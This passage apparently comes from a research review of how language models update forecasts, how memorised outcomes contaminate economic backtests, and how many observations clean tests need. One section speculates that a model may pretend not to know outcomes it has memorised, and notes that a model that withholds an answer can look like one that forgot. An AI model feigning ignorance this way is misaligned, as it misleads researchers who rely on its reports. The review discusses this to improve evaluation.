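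They checked the corrections on a simulated agent that updated its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. They added about as much noise as they had estimated in the judge's readings and simulated 300 runs. The brackets show 95% intervals.

| Rational agent | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Slope M | −0.035 (−0.041 to −0.030) | 0.002 (−0.003 to 0.007) |
| Excess movement | 0.024 (0.021 to 0.027) | −0.001 (−0.004 to 0.002) |

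Without the correction, both tests would have classed a perfectly rational agent as over-reacting.

Akke and colleagues then tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the design of experiments in chemistry and biology. In each of ten rounds, a model saw all the results so far and chose a new batch of experiments, whose results the researchers looked up in existing datasets. GPT-5-mini read the model's reasoning in each round and estimated, for every ingredient or condition, the probability that each option belonged to the best combination. The analysis of beliefs covered 1,350 runs on six datasets.

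The models still over-reacted after the corrections, with a negative slope and excessive movement in every round. Beliefs moved about three times as much in the first update as in later ones. The researchers removed the chemical names from some prompts, and in others disguised the problem as a choice among cars, animals and trees. The models over-reacted in all versions, so knowledge of chemistry was not the cause.

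The correction assumes that the noise in one round is unrelated to the noise in the next, which may not be true. The models mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning texts. If a model tests an option for two or three rounds just to explore it, and the judge mistakes this for belief, the error lasts for those rounds and then disappears. The instrument would not fully remove such an error, and what remained would look like over-reaction. Akke and colleagues partly address this by reporting that in 35% of batches, an option the judge rated most likely was not among those the model chose, so the judge was not simply copying the choices.

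### Why the two studies disagree

Noise can't explain the disagreement, because it lowers M, and He and colleagues found a positive M without correcting for it. If noise affected their results, the true slopes were probably higher. For example, if beliefs had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points across questions and the judge's readings had independent noise of 5 points, the average measured slope of 0.037 for step-by-step forecasts would correspond to a true slope of about 0.09.

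The way their judge was given the reasoning could also have pushed their slopes upwards. It received the whole chain at once and was instructed to base each probability only on the steps up to that point. A judge that has seen the conclusion may still shift its early readings towards it. If so, a high early reading partly indicates that the belief is about to rise, and M is positive even for a rational forecaster. The judges agreed fairly well with one another and with two human raters, but the humans did the task in the same way, so their agreement doesn't rule this out. The effect on any single step would be small unless the hindsight was strong, so it probably explains only part of the result. The judge used by Akke and colleagues read each round separately.

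The most obvious difference between the studies is that only one gave the models new data. Reasoning without new data could strengthen a model's first opinion, and the same model could still give too much weight to new results. In that case, both studies' findings would be correct for their own settings. Gao and colleagues' finding that Qwen3-32B over-reacts to series of numbers also fits this explanation.

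Models do not always over-react to new information. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* gave models news from after their training cutoff. Their forecasts often moved in the right direction, but by much less than those of human forecasters. People may be a poor standard, since the geopolitical forecasters studied by Augenblick and Rabin moved 20% too much. A model that moves less could therefore be closer to the right amount, though this may explain only part of the gap.

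*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) also describes cautious models. For events that later happened, models with access to news sources and market prices mostly gave lower probabilities than the market did. Llama 4 Scout's forecasts remained hesitant even when the market price implied near certainty. This is weaker evidence about updating because it compares the levels of the forecasts rather than how they changed, and it covers only events that happened.

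The strength of the evidence may matter more than whether it is new. Akke and colleagues cite experiments with card draws in which people over-react to weak evidence and under-react to strong evidence, and say that language models also over-react to weak evidence. A few noisy measurements are weak evidence, while a news report can almost settle a question. The model probably matters too. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, the study they cite for language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten questions about beliefs correctly, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash got five right. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to vary the strength of the evidence and keep the task, the model and the judge the same.

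### Whether models learn from a prompt as a Bayesian would

Machine-learning researchers use the martingale property to study in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats this ability as Bayesian inference about a hidden concept behind the examples. If in-context learning were exactly Bayesian, a model's predictions would have the martingale property.

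The evidence so far comes mostly from simple settings. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) reviews a theoretical result that an ideal predictor trained on a mixture of certain statistical processes learns from its prompt as a Bayesian would. It also describes experiments that compare small models with exact Bayesian answers in controlled tasks, and concludes that trained models can approximate those answers. Neither result shows that a large model updates as a Bayesian would when given an ordinary prompt.

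In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note that Fabian Falck and coauthors had found violations of the martingale property in artificial tasks such as generating random numbers. For a more typical test, Kim and Lee's team had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one continuous output, so that each answer became part of the prompt for the next. The model's own answers contain no news about the question, so its average probabilities should not have changed, but they drifted for roughly the first five answers and then settled.

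The drift was much smaller when the researchers first put five answers from separate calls into the prompt. On one set of common-sense questions, this also raised accuracy from 50% to 78%, the same as when they asked each question once in the normal way. But the calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and how often it was right, rose from 0.13 to 0.20, so more consistent beliefs were not always better calibrated. The drift is also a problem for tests that ask for forecasts repeatedly in one conversation, because the model's probabilities may shift without any news.

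A model can also fail with real news even if it updates correctly given its own assumptions. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) explains that the property holds when future data follow the model's own predictions. The researchers could not test this directly on an existing model for decision problems, so they built two versions that can generate such data. Real news, however, may not follow a model's predictions. If a model underestimates how often recessions occur, bad news will keep lowering its growth forecasts, and an observer who knows the true frequency will be able to predict the revisions. The failure would then come from the model's assumptions about the economy, not from how it handles each piece of news.

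### Bad forecasters who pass

A forecaster who ignores all news passes both tests, because M, movement and the reduction in uncertainty are all zero when the forecast for each event never changes. Adding the outcomes exposes such a forecaster only if the fixed probabilities are wrong on average. Someone who gives every event a 30% chance will still pass if 30% of the events happen. Wilkinson and Ferro point out that a forecaster can be calibrated while using only part of the available information, as long as later forecasts keep using whatever the earlier ones used.

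Augenblick and Rabin add that forecasts can pass the test if they would be correct for a different event. A model that confuses two companies with similar names might update perfectly on news about the wrong one, and only the outcomes would reveal the mistake.

A model that has memorized the outcome from its training data also passes these tests, because it can forecast 99% at the start and never revise it. Although the tests can be run without outcomes, they don't protect against this contamination when a researcher uses old questions. Live forecasts avoid the problem.

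Reporting movement and initial uncertainty separately would help to identify a forecaster that ignores the news, because its forecasts barely move even after a major announcement. It would also help to identify one that remembers the answer, because its forecasts are almost certain from the beginning, even on questions that divided experts at the time.

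## How does training on the outcomes spoil the comparison?

Professional forecasters who predicted the unemployment rate in 2008 did not know the outcome, but a language model making the same forecast today may have read it many times in training. This contamination makes the model look more accurate than it is, so comparing it with the human forecasters is unfair. Its effect on tests for bias is harder to see and depends on the test. It can hide a bias, leave it unchanged or make one appear where none exists.

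### How much models remember

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) tested GPT-4o's recall by giving it only the name of a series and a date and asking for the value. The version they used has a knowledge cutoff of October 2023. The table shows the average size of its errors before and after the cutoff.

| Quantity | January 1990 to September 2023 | October 2023 to February 2025 |
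|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Inflation | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| GDP growth | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| S&P 500, daily close | 0.6% | 16.9% |

Recall was weaker for less prominent numbers. Recalled share prices were off by an average of 25% for the smallest fifth of companies and 11% for the largest fifth. For the last decade before the cutoff, the average errors were smaller, at 15% and 3%. Contamination therefore varies by company and year within a single backtest.

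GPT-4o could also often tell when a piece of news had appeared. Given about nine front-page headlines from one day's *Wall Street Journal*, it named the right month and year in 90% of cases and the exact date in 47%. This matters for Bybee's study, which used the same newspaper. A single headline gives fewer clues than nine, but a model that places it in October 2008 can draw on its knowledge of what happened next.

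Whether a model uses what it remembers depends on the prompt. The researchers gave GPT-4o the S&P 500's closing values for the previous two days and asked what the next one was. For days before the cutoff, it got the direction right 81% of the time. When they asked it to "forecast" the next close from the previous two, it was right only 49% of the time, no better than after the cutoff. When they asked for a "forecast" without giving the two earlier values, it was right 74% of the time. Recent data in the prompt seems to make the model predict a value near the last one instead of recalling the next one.

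### Why the answers can't reveal skill

In a backtest, the researcher wants to know what the model would have forecast if its training data had ended on the date in question. But the researcher sees forecasts from the fully trained model, which is usually instructed to ignore later events. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that the researcher can't infer from these forecasts what the model would have predicted without the later data.

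Suppose a model, told that it is 2007, predicts a recession. Perhaps a model trained only on text up to 2007 would have predicted one too, and the instruction worked. Or perhaps that model would have predicted growth, and the recession comes from memory. We can't tell which from the forecast alone. A wrong forecast is no more informative, because it could be a real forecasting error or an imitation of someone who doesn't know the outcome. Further training to make the model forget has the same problem unless someone can inspect its internal workings, because a model that has forgotten the outcome and one that has learned to withhold it may give identical answers.

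The proof is this strong because it makes no assumption about how an instruction affects the model. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, are more optimistic, and argue that economists can manage leakage through their choice of model and research design. But experiments give little reason to rely on instructions. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked for GDP growth in each quarter. These are the results for 2011 to 2023:

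| Where the instruction appeared | Quarters answered | Right about whether growth exceeded 2.5% | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 50 of 51 | 98% | 0.05 points |
| User's message only | 18 of 50 | 67% | 0.61 points |
| Both | 13 of 51 | 69% | 0.59 points |

When the instruction appeared only in the system prompt, it had no visible effect, since the model had also scored 98% for the years before 2011. The researchers contrast this with a score of 40% after the true cutoff, but that comparison is weak because it covers at most six quarters, and the model got the direction of change right in all of them. The average errors, 0.05 points against 0.95 after the true cutoff, are better evidence of recall. When the instruction appeared in the user's message, it mostly produced refusals, which don't show that the model had stopped using the outcomes it was trained on.

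### Masking names and dates

Researchers often remove names and dates so that a model can't tell what it is forecasting. Lopez-Lira and colleagues replaced names, numbers, places and dates with placeholders in transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss their results with investors. From one such transcript, GPT-4o still identified the company as the furniture company Ethan Allen and the period as the first quarter of 2018. It identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, in 66% of calls by large companies and in 31% of calls by small ones.

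However, the model also needs the date to recall what a share price did next. It identified the right quarter for 93% of Apple's calls, but for no more than 7% of the calls by any of the other six technology giants in the test. For large companies in general, the figure was 8%.

Short texts reveal even less about the company. From a single masked headline, GPT-4o named the right company 7.5% of the time among the largest firms, but always naming the firm with the most headlines would have scored 7.0%. The researchers also reduced headlines to one sentence about their likely economic effect. From these sentences, the model identified Apple in 46% of Apple's cases before the knowledge cutoff and 39% after it, and Tesla in about 27% of Tesla's cases in both periods. The later news was not in its training data, so much of this recognition must come from general knowledge of the companies or from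 guessing famous names.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that a model may use other clues, such as the industry, even when it can't name the company. Masking may therefore have failed even if the model doesn't recognise the company, and a model that does recognise it may still not have recalled the outcome. They also cite a study by Paul Glasserman and Caden Lin in which masked headlines gave better return forecasts than the originals, even within the training period. The company names apparently distracted the model more than they helped it. If masking changes a result, the cause may therefore be the removal of this distraction as well as the loss of remembered outcomes.

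These masking tests all used text, so they don't show that a model can recognise an unlabelled list of returns, the format that Chen and colleagues and Gao and colleagues used.

### Blurred memories

A model can leak the future without remembering it exactly. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, asked Claude Sonnet 3.5, an Anthropic model, for US data going back to the 1940s. It recalled unemployment and, for recent decades, inflation closely, but missed many of the quarterly swings in GDP growth. The researchers then checked whether its GDP figures matched the first release or the fully revised data. They fitted each set of answers for 1980 to 2019 as a weighted average of the two:

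| Figure requested | Weight on first release | Weight on revised figure |
|---|---|---|
| First release | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Fully revised | 0.41 | 0.59 |

Even when asked for the first release, the model put about a third of the weight on later revisions. A model asked to forecast as if it were 1995 would therefore start with more accurate information about the economy than anyone had then.

Crane and colleagues also tested whether the next quarter's data affected the model's recall of GDP growth in the current quarter, after they had told it not to use later data. They measured the next quarter's surprise as actual GDP growth minus the forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The surprise alone had no significant relation to the model's errors. After they controlled for current and past growth and for the survey forecast, a one-point surprise was associated with an estimate about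 0.27 points higher in the data for 1960 to 1989, and 0.16 points higher for 1990 to 2024 without 2020. The effect disappeared over the whole period when 2020 was included. The researchers call this evidence preliminary. The test assumes that the survey forecasts are close to efficient, which the tests on human forecasters make doubtful.

The model also made mistakes about which data had already been published. For every day in a 60-week period from January 2014, the researchers asked which month's data was the latest available for each of 13 indicators, and repeated each question ten times. On 20.2% of days, most of the answers for at least one indicator named a month whose data had not yet been published. These mistakes were most common just before a release. The model made the opposite mistake, naming an older month when newer data was available, even more often. When the researchers told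 the model to be less cautious, it cited old data less often and unpublished data more often.

Crane and colleagues suggest that such models' imprecise recall leaks later information into their forecasts, which raises accuracy, and also introduces mistakes, which lower it. The two effects can roughly offset each other, so a plausible accuracy score is no evidence of a clean backtest. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT's inflation forecasts matched existing benchmarks in backtests but were largely inaccurate when made live.

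### Changing only the date

Because contamination is so hard to remove, some researchers try to detect it instead, as *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave a model the latest US interest rate, inflation and GDP growth, and asked for a forecast one year ahead. They told it to use no other knowledge from the past three years. They then repeated the prompt with the same numbers but the date changed to February 2030. A model that follows the instruction should give the same range of answers to both prompts.

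They tested three open models, Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, on 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 draws for each prompt. All three models failed the test for all three variables. The gaps were especially large around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic of 2020. Given the figures for November 2008, the models usually identified the start of a recession if the prompt gave the real date, but put more emphasis on the risk of inflation if it said 2030. Given the figures for May 2021, they forecast higher growth under the real date because they identified a recovery from the pandemic.

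Failing this test shows that the date gives the model extra information, but not that this information includes the outcome. A forecaster in November 2008 also knew about the banking crisis. Most of the explanations that Eliseev and Seleznev read referred to events before the forecast date, and only a few mentioned later ones. In the clearest case, Qwen3's explanation for a forecast made from August 2008 cited the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

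They also ran a version in which the model could use everything up to the forecast date. All three models failed again, but in this version the real date should matter, because it lets the model use background that a forecaster at the time would have had. A backtest is still a poor guide to future accuracy, because the model will know much less about the months before a live forecast.

A model's forecasts might also change with the date for no good reason. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev moved the cutoff to August 2025 and compared forecasts for different future dates. The differences were mostly small, although Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the season. Similar forecasts would not rule out leakage, because the same leaked information could affect both forecasts being compared.

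### What recall does to each test

To see how memory affects the tests for bias, we have to assume how it enters the forecast. The simplest assumption is a weighted average:

forecast = (1 − w) × rational forecast + w × outcome

If a model's forecast puts weight w on the remembered outcome and 1 − w on the rational forecast, its error is (1 − w) times the rational forecaster's error. With w = 0.2, errors shrink by 20% and the mean squared error by 36%, so the model would beat an equally skilled human by a wide margin. The value 0.2 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured w for the studies in question.

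For the error-on-revision regression, let N be the news between the two forecasts and L the news after the second one. Let w₁ and w₂ be the weights at the two dates. Then

revision = (1 − w₁) × N + (w₂ − w₁) × L

error = (1 − w₂) × L

If the weight stays the same, L drops out of the revision and the slope is zero, as it should be for a rational forecaster. A biased forecaster's slope doesn't change either, because a constant weight shrinks the errors and the revisions by the same proportion. Steady recall therefore distorts this test less than it distorts an accuracy score.

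If the weight changes, some of the later news gets into the revision. When N and L are unrelated and have equal variances, the slope is

b = (1 − w₂)(w₂ − w₁) / [(1 − w₁)² + (w₂ − w₁)²]

If w rises from 0.2 to 0.5, b is 0.15/0.73, or about 0.2. The forecaster seems to under-react, but only because the model relied more on memory the second time. If w falls from 0.5 to 0.2, b is −0.24/0.34, or about −0.7, which looks like severe over-reaction.

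Both changes are plausible. The weight could rise as a release approaches, because Claude was most often wrong then about what had been published. It could fall if the later prompt contains more recent data, which discouraged recall in GPT-4o. A rising weight can also hide a real bias. Suppose a model without memory of the outcomes would have a slope of −0.375, and its errors and revisions had equal variance. If the weight w rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the measured slope is zero.

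The return predictability test is much more sensitive, because the forecast is on the right-hand side and contains part of the return it is supposed to predict. Take returns with a variance of 1 and an extrapolative forecast whose covariance with them is −0.1. Adding recall changes the covariance to

−0.1 × (1 − w) + w

This is zero when w = 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, so a small amount of memory is enough to hide that the forecasts point in the wrong direction. The table shows the slope for this forecaster, assuming its own forecasts have a variance of 0.25, and for a rational one whose forecasts explain 4% of the variance in returns.

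| Weight on the outcome | Slope, extrapolative forecaster | Slope, rational forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 1.0 |
| 9% | 0 | 2.7 |
| 24% | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.9 |

With a weight of 24% on the remembered outcome, the extrapolative forecaster has the same slope as an unbiased one. The rational forecaster fails the test if it remembers the outcomes at all. A slope of 2.7 suggests that it is far too cautious and that users should magnify its forecasts. That would be a serious mistake with live forecasts, because the model has no outcome to recall.

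Recall also affects the tests that need no outcomes. A model can fail them if it partly remembers the answer, although it would pass with perfect recall. Suppose the evidence implies a 50% chance for each event, and new evidence will move this to 70% or 30%. With w = 0.2, the model starts at 60% for events that will happen and 40% for those that won't. After the new evidence, its forecasts average about 66% for the first group and 34% for the second. Beliefs move further in the direction they already lean, so regressing changes on prior beliefs would wrongly indicate entrenchment.

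### Does contamination only work against finding bias?

Researchers who find a bias in a backtest that may be contaminated can argue that knowing the outcomes should make the errors smaller, so any bias that still shows up must be real and is probably larger than it looks. Lopez-Lira and colleagues rely on a related idea when they assume that memorization can only raise accuracy before the cutoff.

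The defence works for the first step of the extrapolation test, which regresses forecasts on past returns. If recall has a constant weight in the forecasts, it pulls the measured response toward that of actual returns but can't push it past that. If 10% of Qwen's forecasts in the study by Gao and colleagues came from memory, its response to a 10-point return without recall would have been about 4.4 points instead of the measured 3.9. Chen and colleagues' check after the knowledge cutoff also supports the defence.

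The same reasoning applies to a negative slope in the return predictability test, such as the one Bybee found, because recall pushes that slope upwards. But passing the test doesn't show that a model is unbiased, because recall may have hidden the bias.

The defence fails for the error-on-revision regression whenever the weight changes between forecasts, because a rational forecaster can then appear to under-react or over-react. It can also fail for a simple average error if the model has memorised some outcomes better than others. Suppose growth is equally likely to be one point above or below normal, and nothing known in advance helps predict which. The rational forecast is always normal growth. A model that gives memorised slumps a weight of 0.5 and has not memorised the booms will predict half a point below normal before each slump and normal growth before each boom. It will look pessimistic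 because its forecasts are a quarter of a point too low on average. The large gaps in the fake date tests around 2008 and 2020 make such selective memory plausible, though they could also come from legitimate background knowledge.

Bybee's result on professional forecasters is the most exposed to contamination. It rests on a correlation of 0.14 between their errors and GPT-3.5's answers. If the professionals were perfectly rational, no news available at the time could predict their errors. The correlation would still be 0.14 if the model's answers put a weight of 12% on those errors, through its knowledge of the outcomes, and 88% on unrelated news with the same variance. Contamination would then have made rational forecasters look irrational. Bybee's check after the cutoff did not cover this test, so it can't rule that out.

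### When the bias may be a performance

These calculations all assume that memorized outcomes move the forecast toward the truth. Lopez-Lira and colleagues raise the possibility that a model may instead pretend not to know an outcome it has memorized, in order to be helpful. A researcher would then be measuring how well it pretends. They have no direct proof of this, but their GDP experiment shows why it matters.

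When the instruction to ignore everything after 2010 was in the user's message, GPT-4o's answers for later quarters were 0.60 points too high on average. The average miss was 0.61 points, so nearly all the misses were overestimates. A researcher who saw only these 18 answers might conclude that the model is too optimistic about growth. Yet with the instruction in the system prompt, the same model's growth figures for 2011 to 2023 were off by only 0.05 points on average. The answers alone don't show whether the optimism is the model's impression of what someone in 2010 would have expected or a real forecast made without using what it had learned about later years.

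Even a slight tendency to forecast away from the true outcome would undermine the rest of the defence, because a negative slope would no longer prove extrapolation. This tendency corresponds to a negative w in the formula for recall. With w = −0.1, the rational forecaster in the table above would have a slope of about −1.1 instead of 1.

The objection that a model was trained on the outcomes is weak when the prompt doesn't identify the outcome being forecast, as with simulated series and unlabelled stock returns. The evidence that models extrapolate from past numbers is therefore less open to this objection than any result from dated news.

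A model that imitates people well may still be a poor stand-in for them in research. When asked to answer as an investor in 2007, it can draw on later writing about the mood before the crash and on published survey results from that year. Its answers may match the surveys because its training data included those results, and such a match would not help Bybee reconstruct expectations for decades when nobody ran a survey.

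## Which forecasts can be tested cleanly, and how many are needed?

Researchers can keep an outcome out of a model's training data in four ways. They can record forecasts before the outcome exists, ask an existing model about events after its knowledge cutoff, train a model only on text from before a chosen date, or simulate the data. The drawback is usually a long wait, a weak model or an artificial task.

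### Live forecasts

From May 2024 to June 2025, Alam and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, for live hourly forecasts of US consumer price inflation in the current month and each of the next 12. They also ran a backtest with the same prompt, in which the model made forecasts as if on each day from January 2019 to April 2024. The table compares the model's current-month estimates with those of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland.

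| Period | Mean squared error, ChatGPT | Mean squared error, Cleveland Fed | Ratio | Wrong direction, ChatGPT | Wrong direction, Cleveland Fed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest, before the cutoff | 0.217 | 0.098 | 2.2 | 24% | 18% |
| Backtest, after the cutoff | 0.230 | 0.018 | 12.8 | 67% | 8% |
| Live | 0.080 | 0.011 | 7.3 | 54% | 15% |

ChatGPT's live errors look small because inflation had become much steadier, so the ratio is a better measure of its accuracy. ChatGPT did fairly well in the backtest up to April 2023, the earlier of two cutoff dates that OpenAI has given for this model. Its relative accuracy then fell sharply, a year before the live forecasts began. This timing suggests that the cause was the training data rather than a difference between live and backtest prompts. The live record is short, though, and the 54% figure represents seven wrong directions out of 13.

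One backtest result is hard to explain unless the model remembered later data from its training. When it was given a date in May 2021 and asked to forecast inflation a year later, 17.5% of its forecasts were 8.6%. Inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years, and the actual figure for May 2022 was 8.5%.

The live forecasts for the following year also hardly changed from month to month, whatever inflation did. The model could not react to recent news, because it had no internet access and its training data ended at least five months before the first live forecast. Its forecasts therefore looked like extreme under-reaction. With such small revisions, an error-on-revision regression would have picked up little except sampling noise, which looks like over-reaction. When Alam and colleagues added Bing search results to the prompt, the forecasts moved more but did not necessarily become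 more accurate.

Live testing therefore removed the model's knowledge of recent months as well as its memory of the outcomes, so contamination alone can't explain the drop in accuracy. Newer models that run their own searches do respond to news. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, GPT-5's live estimate of US inflation for March 2026 rose from about 2.7% to about 3% on April 8, the day a government report showed falling gasoline stocks and Federal Reserve minutes warned of higher inflation. Across 16 indicators, weighted by how strongly each moves share prices, GPT-5 did as well as the consensus of professional forecasters.

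### Events after the cutoff

A researcher who can't wait for new outcomes can ask an older model about events after its training cutoff. *Inflation attitudes of large language models* (Anesti, Hill and Joseph, 2026), a Bank of England study, used a version of GPT-3.5 whose training data ended in September 2021. UK inflation then rose to its highest level in decades, peaking in October 2022.

The researchers had the model answer the Bank's Inflation Attitudes Survey in the role of each of the 4,472 people who took part in February 2023. Each prompt described the person and gave recent price rises: 17% for food, 9.8% for restaurants and cafes, 88% for energy and 5% for everything else. They also tried prompts without the price information. These are the average answers:

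| Inflation | Real respondents | Model, with price information | Model, without it | Official figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the past year | 8.6% | 9.4% | 2.7% | 9.2% |
| Expected in one year | 5.1% | 6.1% | 3.5% | 3.8% |
| Expected in two years | 3.8% | 5.6% | 3.5% | |
| Expected in five years | 3.9% | 5.4% | 3.3% | |

The second-to-last column suggests that the model had no prior information about the surge, so its response came from the prompt. It then forecast that high inflation would last longer than people expected. The close match in the first row is partly due to tuning, because the researchers chose a temperature of 1.5 to match an earlier round of the survey. At temperature zero, the model's average for the past year was 10.8%.

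The one-year forecast was 2.3 points too high. All 4,472 simulated answers are scored against a single inflation figure, so one unexpected fall in energy prices, rather than over-reaction to the surge, could explain the whole error.

A model's knowledge also goes out of date as events move away from its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, scored five leading models on ForecastBench questions that were all settled at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so no model could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did better, relative to human crowds, on the earlier questions than on the later ones. In a common check for contamination, which compares accuracy before and after the cutoff, the same pattern would count as evidence of memorisation.

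Zhang and Stadie suggest two better checks. One is to look for a sudden drop in accuracy exactly at the training cutoff, which is a sign that the model memorized outcomes, because accuracy based on ordinary knowledge should decline gradually. The other is to take the tested model's change in accuracy and subtract the change for another model that has seen none of the outcomes, provided both models' knowledge goes out of date in the same way.

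### Leaks that survive a cutoff

These checks require the true cutoff, and developers' statements are not always reliable. For GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI gave April 2023 when it announced the model and December 2023 in its documentation. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, searched the main training text of OLMo-2, an open model, for passages from Federal Reserve statements and minutes. The latest passage they found was from November 2022, a year before the stated cutoff. A stated cutoff that is too late is harmless for a test, but if it is too early, the training data may include the outcomes being forecast.

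Later facts can also enter through fine-tuning, the further training that developers do after the main training, often using people's ratings of the model's answers. Anesti and colleagues asked other GPT versions about UK inflation without giving them any price information. The average answer was about three percentage points higher for each year later that OpenAI released a version. Later versions followed this trend even when they had the same stated cutoff of September 2021. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning brought in news of the inflation surge, although other changes between versions could have contributed. They also quizzed their chosen version about later events, and its answers stayed the same up to December 2025.

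Search tools cause a more obvious leak. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, the models kept estimating for five days after a release, and their estimates jumped to the published figure. In a backtest, a search tool could find that figure from the start unless a filter blocks pages published after the forecast date. Filters rely on dates, and many web pages have none or keep their original date after someone edits them. An old article may also appear next to links to recent headlines. Researchers can avoid these problems by letting the model search only a frozen collection of documents, but *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* cautions that they still need to check whether the results agree with live performance.

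### Models trained only on old text

A more thorough solution is to train a separate model for each date. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) introduced ChronoGPT, a series of small models trained only on text published before their cutoffs. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), the same team taught versions with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024 to follow instructions. They used about 425,000 examples of requests and answers, many written by modern language models. To keep out later knowledge, they used only examples that GPT-4.1 classified, with full confidence, as text someone could have written before 2000.

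The team tested for leaks of later information by having the models complete sentences about major events, such as the 2003 SARS outbreak. The models completed 76 of 80 sentences correctly when the event came before their cutoff, and none of 76 when it came after. This suggests that knowledge of famous later events had not leaked, but the test would not detect a leaked GDP figure.

The ChronoGPT models are weak. An automatic judge compared their answers with those of Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat, a model of similar size trained on about 31 times as much text. It preferred the 1999 version's answers in 12.6% of cases and the 2024 version's in 16.8%, where 50% would mean equal quality.

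He, Lv and colleagues also used the models to trade on news headlines from 2007 to 2023, using for each year a version trained before that year. The Sharpe ratio was 0.95, compared with 1.53 for Qwen and 1.76 for Llama-3.2-3B, which had both trained on later text. They conclude that at least 54% of the predictability (0.95/1.76) remains without leakage. The rest may have as much to do with ability as with memory, because Llama-3.2-1B had also trained on later text and its Sharpe ratio was only 0.38.

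Two newer series are somewhat better. For *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve 1.3-billion-parameter models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. They selected web pages by the date a crawler copied them, which excluded later edits. They also built the instruction examples for each year from that year's documents, allowing only words from the source and simple connecting words. But the 2024 model scored 23.7% on MMLU, a four-choice exam of academic knowledge on which guessing gives 25%.

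*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) reports results for models with up to 4 billion parameters. The largest averaged 58.1% on seven common-sense tests, compared with 48.9% for ChronoGPT and 69.2% for Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary Google model of the same size. The 11-point gap with Gemma-3-4B is not negligible, though the paper argues that avoiding later text reduces performance very little. Gemma-3-4B is also far behind the models people now ask for forecasts.

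A bias in one of these dated models is therefore weak evidence about a leading model, but dated models are useful for comparison. Arunkumar and colleagues gave models only the name of a quarter and asked whether US growth had exceeded 2%. They measured how often a model rated a strong quarter above a weak one, which guessing would do half the time. Dated models that could not have seen most of the outcomes scored 64%, apparently from general associations with dates and periods. Ordinary models scored 66% to 83%. Only the excess over the dated models' 64% is evidence of memory, so a score of 66% provides almost none.

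Simulated series avoid the problem, and the researcher can generate thousands of them. But a model that over-reacts to simulated numbers may respond quite differently to a newspaper report.

### How many outcomes a test needs

A clean test can still be too small to find a bias. Suppose a model's forecast errors have a true correlation of r with its revisions. With n independent observations, the measured correlation varies around r with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. It is significant at the 5% level if it lies more than 1.96/√n from zero. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, r must be another 0.84/√n beyond that threshold. Adding the two gives r = 2.8/√n, or

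n = (2.8/r)²

For r = 0.14, the correlation Bybee found between professional forecasters' errors and GPT-3.5's answers, the required n is 400, or 100 years of quarterly data. For r = 0.3, it is about 87, or nearly 22 years.

A correlation of 0.14 can reflect a sizable bias. The slope b equals the correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of the errors and divided by that of the revisions. If the errors' standard deviation is twice that of the revisions, a correlation of 0.14 corresponds to a slope of 0.28, which means every revision would have to be 28% larger to remove the bias. Detecting a bias of this size reliably would still take a century of quarterly forecasts.

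Comparisons of accuracy have the same difficulty. Arunkumar and colleagues fed language models' readings of Federal Reserve documents into a statistical forecast of US growth. Their 150 forecasts covered only 50 quarters. The test could reliably detect only differences of about 9% to 13% or more in the typical error, while the largest advantage of any model trained on later text was 3.4%. Leaving out 2020 or 2021 changed the sign of most of the differences.

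### More series and shorter horizons

Forecasting more indicators helps, but less than their number suggests, because a recession or a jump in oil prices affects many of them at once. With m series, each period provides about

m / (1 + (m − 1)c)

independent observations. Here c is the correlation between two series in the product of error and revision, the quantity from which the regression estimates its slope. If the forecasts are unbiased, c is roughly the correlation between the two series' errors times the correlation between their revisions. When both are 0.5, c is 0.25. Sixteen indicators then count as 3.4 independent ones, and even a thousand would count as no more than four.

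The table shows how long different records take to reach the required size. It assumes that each period is independent of the next.

| Record | To detect 0.14 | To detect 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| One quarterly series | 100 years | 22 years |
| One monthly series | 33 years | 7 years |
| 16 unrelated monthly series | 2 years | 6 months |
| 16 monthly series, c = 0.25 | 10 years | 2 years |
| 30 unrelated questions a day | 2 weeks | 3 days |
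| 30 questions a day, c = 0.25 | 16 weeks | 3 to 4 weeks |

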